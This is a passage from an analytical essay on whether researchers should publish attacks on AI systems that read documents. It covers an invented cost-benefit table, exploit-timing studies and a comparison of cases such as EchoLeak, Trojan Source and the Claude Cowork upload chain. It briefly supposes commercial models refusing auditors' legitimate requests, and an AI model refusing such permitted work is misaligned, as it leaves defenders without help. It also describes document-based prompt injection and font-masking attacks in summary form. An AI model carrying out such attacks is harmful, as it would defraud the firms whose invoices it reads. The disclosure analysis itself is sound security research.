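Publishing an item prevents a loss equal to the number of firms that protect themselves because of it, multiplied by what each would otherwise have lost. It also causes a loss equal to the number of extra successful attacks, multiplied by the loss from each.

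The numbers in this example are invented. A flaw in font handling lets an attacker change the bank account number that a model reads from an invoice. It affects 2,000 firms, of which 1,900 use the same hosted assistant and 100 have built their own pipelines. Attackers who already know the flaw cost each exposed firm an average of $5,000 a year, and each successful attack costs $50,000. The assistant's vendor has received everything privately, so it can start work on a fix without a public release.

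The fix repairs the hosted assistant, which removes 95% of the targets but leaves the other 100 firms exposed. The example assumes that extra attacks also fall by 95%. Each item's figures are what it adds to the items above it over one year, and fractions of an attack are averages.

| Item (all figures invented) | Time of release | Firms protected | Loss averted | Extra successful attacks | Loss added | Net effect |
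|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism description | Before the fix | 300 | $1,500,000 | 10 | $500,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Canaries | Before the fix | 100 | $500,000 | 2 | $100,000 | +$400,000 |
| Generator | Before the fix | 20 | $100,000 | 20 | $1,000,000 | −$900,000 |
| Mechanism description | After the fix | 30 | $150,000 | 0.5 | $25,000 | +$125,000 |
| Canaries | After the fix | 10 | $50,000 | 0.1 | $5,000 | +$45,000 |
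| Generator | After the fix | 20 | $100,000 | 1 | $50,000 | +$50,000 |

The generator becomes worth releasing after the fix only because the 20 firms that use it all run their own pipelines and are still exposed. If the fix had protected them too, there would be no security reason to release the generator, because it would prevent no losses. The researcher therefore needs to know both how many targets the fix has removed and who still needs an item after it.

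Publishing the description reduces total losses only if enough of the hosted assistant's customers can act on the warning. The example assumes that 270 of them start checking account numbers by hand. If none did, the description would protect only the 30 firms with their own pipelines. It would prevent $150,000 in losses and cause $500,000, a net increase of $350,000. Måløy's argument for publishing without a fix also assumes that those warned can act.

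The result for releasing the generator before the fix depends most on the assumption that the attackers couldn't have managed without it. Release averts $100,000 in losses, the cost of two attacks, so the net effect becomes positive if more than 18 of the 20 extra attacks would have happened anyway. That is more plausible for attacks that use white text than for those that use a font's internal tables.

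The generator's small benefit after the fix could also easily become a net loss. If 15% of the original targets were still exposed instead of 5%, the generator would lead to three extra attacks. These would cost $150,000, more than the $100,000 in losses it prevents.

The formula counts only security losses, as Shevlane and Dafoe's framework does. A public benchmark that lets outsiders check a vendor's claims has scientific value even if it prevents no fraud.

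### What happened after exploits for ordinary software came out

The best evidence on these quantities comes from ordinary software. The seventh volume of Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021) covers almost 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna, which sells software for managing security flaws, commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The analysts combined patching records from nearly 500 organisations with detections of real attacks, and compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with those whose code came out after it.

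When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks happened an average of 98 days earlier relative to the patch. Organisations took an average of 63 days to install fixes, compared with 53 when the patch came first. Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code had almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

An earlier report in the series left open another explanation. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* noted that public code might help security companies detect attacks that were already happening. Kenna Security tested this in the later volume and found that detection rules tended to arrive later when the code preceded the patch. Fewer than 0.2% of detections occurred on the day a rule went into use, so a backlog of hidden attacks probably doesn't explain the result.

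Kenna goes too far in claiming to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days. The analysts counted the days from the release of the patch, so a slow patch would make the attacks look early even if the exploit code had no effect. A flaw that is easy to attack or is in a popular product may also attract both exploit writers and criminals. The patching records show how fast customers installed fixes, so we can't use them to determine whether publicity made vendors write fixes sooner.

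Public code is not necessary for an attack either. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws therefore had no known public code. Attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with code and about 2.6% of those without. The choice of which flaws to write code for could partly explain this large difference.

Even when a patch comes first, customers may have little time to install it. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 public exploits to CVEs and found that 14% were published before the patch and another 23% within a week after it.

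This interval may be getting shorter. Across the 3,549 flaws paired with exploits in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the median time from disclosure to the first trusted exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Most of the fall happened by 2023, before general-purpose AI hacking agents were in operation. The zero is partly due to rounding to whole days. If the years refer to when each flaw became public, the recent figures are also biased downwards, because slow exploits for new flaws don't exist yet.

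### How far this applies to hosted AI services

Hosted assistants avoid one of the main dangers in these studies, which is slow patching. Kenna found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. The vendor of a hosted assistant can update every customer at once. Attackers also can't study the fix as easily, because customers don't get a copy of the program. According to *CyberBinGym* (2026), comparing a program before and after a patch can guide an attacker to a working exploit. Once a vendor has really removed a flaw, publication should be safer than it is for installed software.

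The 15-fold difference in attacks is a poor guide to document fraud. Ordinary exploit code can let a criminal scan the internet for vulnerable machines and attack them automatically. Document fraud requires a believable file and a person or agent who acts on the result, so public code may increase it less. A tool that also writes the false content, as MalDoc does, makes a believable file easier to produce.

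Kenna could count attacks because network sensors detect them. When an AI system misreads a document, it may trigger no alarm, so a lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence about document fraud than it would be about attacks on a web server.

The software studies support holding back attack tools until a fix is ready, but they offer little evidence about how long to wait when nobody knows how to make one.

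### Can withholding code still delay attackers?

Coding agents can now rebuild some attacks from a written description. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested agents on real flaws in web applications. The agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without a description and up to 25% with a brief one.

Later systems did better when they had more to work with. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-GENIE, a system in which several agents collect the public information about a flaw, rebuild the vulnerable software and write a working exploit. According to *FORGE* (2026), it succeeded on 51% of 841 flaws at $2.77 each. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, could not complete the whole process for any flaw. *NICE* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.73 per flaw for an agent that used a cheap model and, where they existed, public proofs of concept. When the agent didn't finish, it could still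 leave a substantial draft for a person to complete.

The closest comparison is *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which uses agents to turn published papers about attacks on language models into running code and reports near-perfect reproduction. If that holds for document attacks, leaving the code out of a detailed paper won't delay an attacker for long.

It may not hold for every kind of document attack. CVE-GENIE uses source code and patches, which hosted AI services don't normally reveal. But file standards are public and many extractors are open source, so an agent can find much of what it needs for a file-format trick. Effective wording is harder to recreate. Few of the attacks that GPT-5.4 wrote for Abdelnabi's team worked against GPT-5.2, although an attacker may need only one that works.

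Withholding code probably still stops people who wouldn't know what to ask a coding agent for, or how to tell whether the result works. It does much less to stop a competent programmer who has a precise description of the mechanism. To delay that programmer, a researcher has to withhold some of the technical detail too, which makes the paper less useful to defenders.

Coding agents help auditors too, which weakens the argument that defenders need the code because they are short of time. Suppose that, in the invented example, agents let 95% of the extra attackers and 95% of the firms build their own generator. Releasing one before the fix would then cause a net loss of $45,000 instead of $900,000, so the decision to publish would matter much less.

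Publishing an attack generator would help auditors more than attackers only if AI agents helped attackers make attack files much more than they helped auditors. This could happen if commercial models refused auditors' requests for attack files while criminals used freely downloadable models without such restrictions. Auditors would then depend on a published generator that attackers no longer needed.

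Researchers could test how long withholding code delays an attack by giving the same agent a general description of a document attack, a full account of its mechanism, or the original code. They would record how long the agent takes in each case to produce a harmless file that works on a test extractor. The delay would be the extra time the agent needs when it has the full account but not the code.

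### The cases compared

Publishing Trojan Source and EchoLeak probably prevented more harm than it caused, because several fixes for Trojan Source were ready or nearly ready and Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak.

The case for release is weakest for the exact wording that Collu's team used to get favourable reviews, which the team could have sent privately to the AI companies. Linking to code for Prism would make Li's paper more useful to defenders, with almost no benefit to attackers.

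In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and Ming promised to release benchmark evidence but no tool for generating attacks. The later version links to the dataset and code, which developers who choose their own extractors can use immediately. The accompanying scanner takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic PDF, while rendering the page and reading it with OCR takes more than 20 seconds. But the scanner's font rules flagged 6.8% of 4,722 ordinary academic papers.

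These judgements are uncertain because researchers rarely looked for misuse after publishing. In the table, "none known" under "Withheld" means only that the published accounts mention nothing withheld.

| Case | Who could fix it | State of the fix at publication | Already public | Released | Withheld | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF Mirage, 2017 | Online services; the PDF standard | A proposed check | White text | Attacks and the check | None known | Font masking still worked on some AI systems in 2026 |
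| Trojan Source, 2021 | Makers of compilers, editors and code hosts | Partly ready | A similar idea discussed by Go developers | Paper and working examples | Nothing after 99 days | Nine of 19 organisations committed to a patch |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Microsoft | Complete, according to Microsoft | Prompt injection | An account of the flaw | Not known | Microsoft said no customers were affected |
| Anamorpher, 2025 | AI vendors | Design advice | Image-scaling attacks | Generator | None known | Google did not class the attack as a vulnerability |
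| Review prompts from Collu's team, 2025 | AI vendors | None | Simpler prompts in manuscripts | Stronger prompts | Data, until peer review | Another team adapted one for research |
| LLMail-Inject, 2025 | AI vendors and developers | Combined defences held in the contest | Prompt injection | 208,095 prompts | One commercial defence | Rewritten attacks worked on other tasks |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic | None, according to PromptArmor | The upload weakness | The attack chain | None known | Users got a warning in the launch week |
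| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 2026 | AI vendors | None complete | Prompt injection | Test software and 95 attacks | Most of the 2,679 attacks | Outsiders can't check most of the scoring |
| PDF study by Liu and Ming, 2026 | Extractor maintainers and AI vendors | Partial at best | 11 of 25 mechanisms, or close relatives | Mechanisms, test files, code and scanner | None known in the later version | GPT-5.5 was exposed to three fewer mechanisms than GPT-5.4, for unknown reasons |
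| Copilot for Word, July 2026 | Microsoft | Two mitigations had failed | White text and self-copying prompts | Mechanism and precautions | Full payload | Microsoft was reportedly preparing another fix |
| Office study by Li, 2026 | Extractor maintainers and AI vendors | Prism, as a description | Ordinary Office features | Mechanisms and measurements | No link to code | Too recent to judge |
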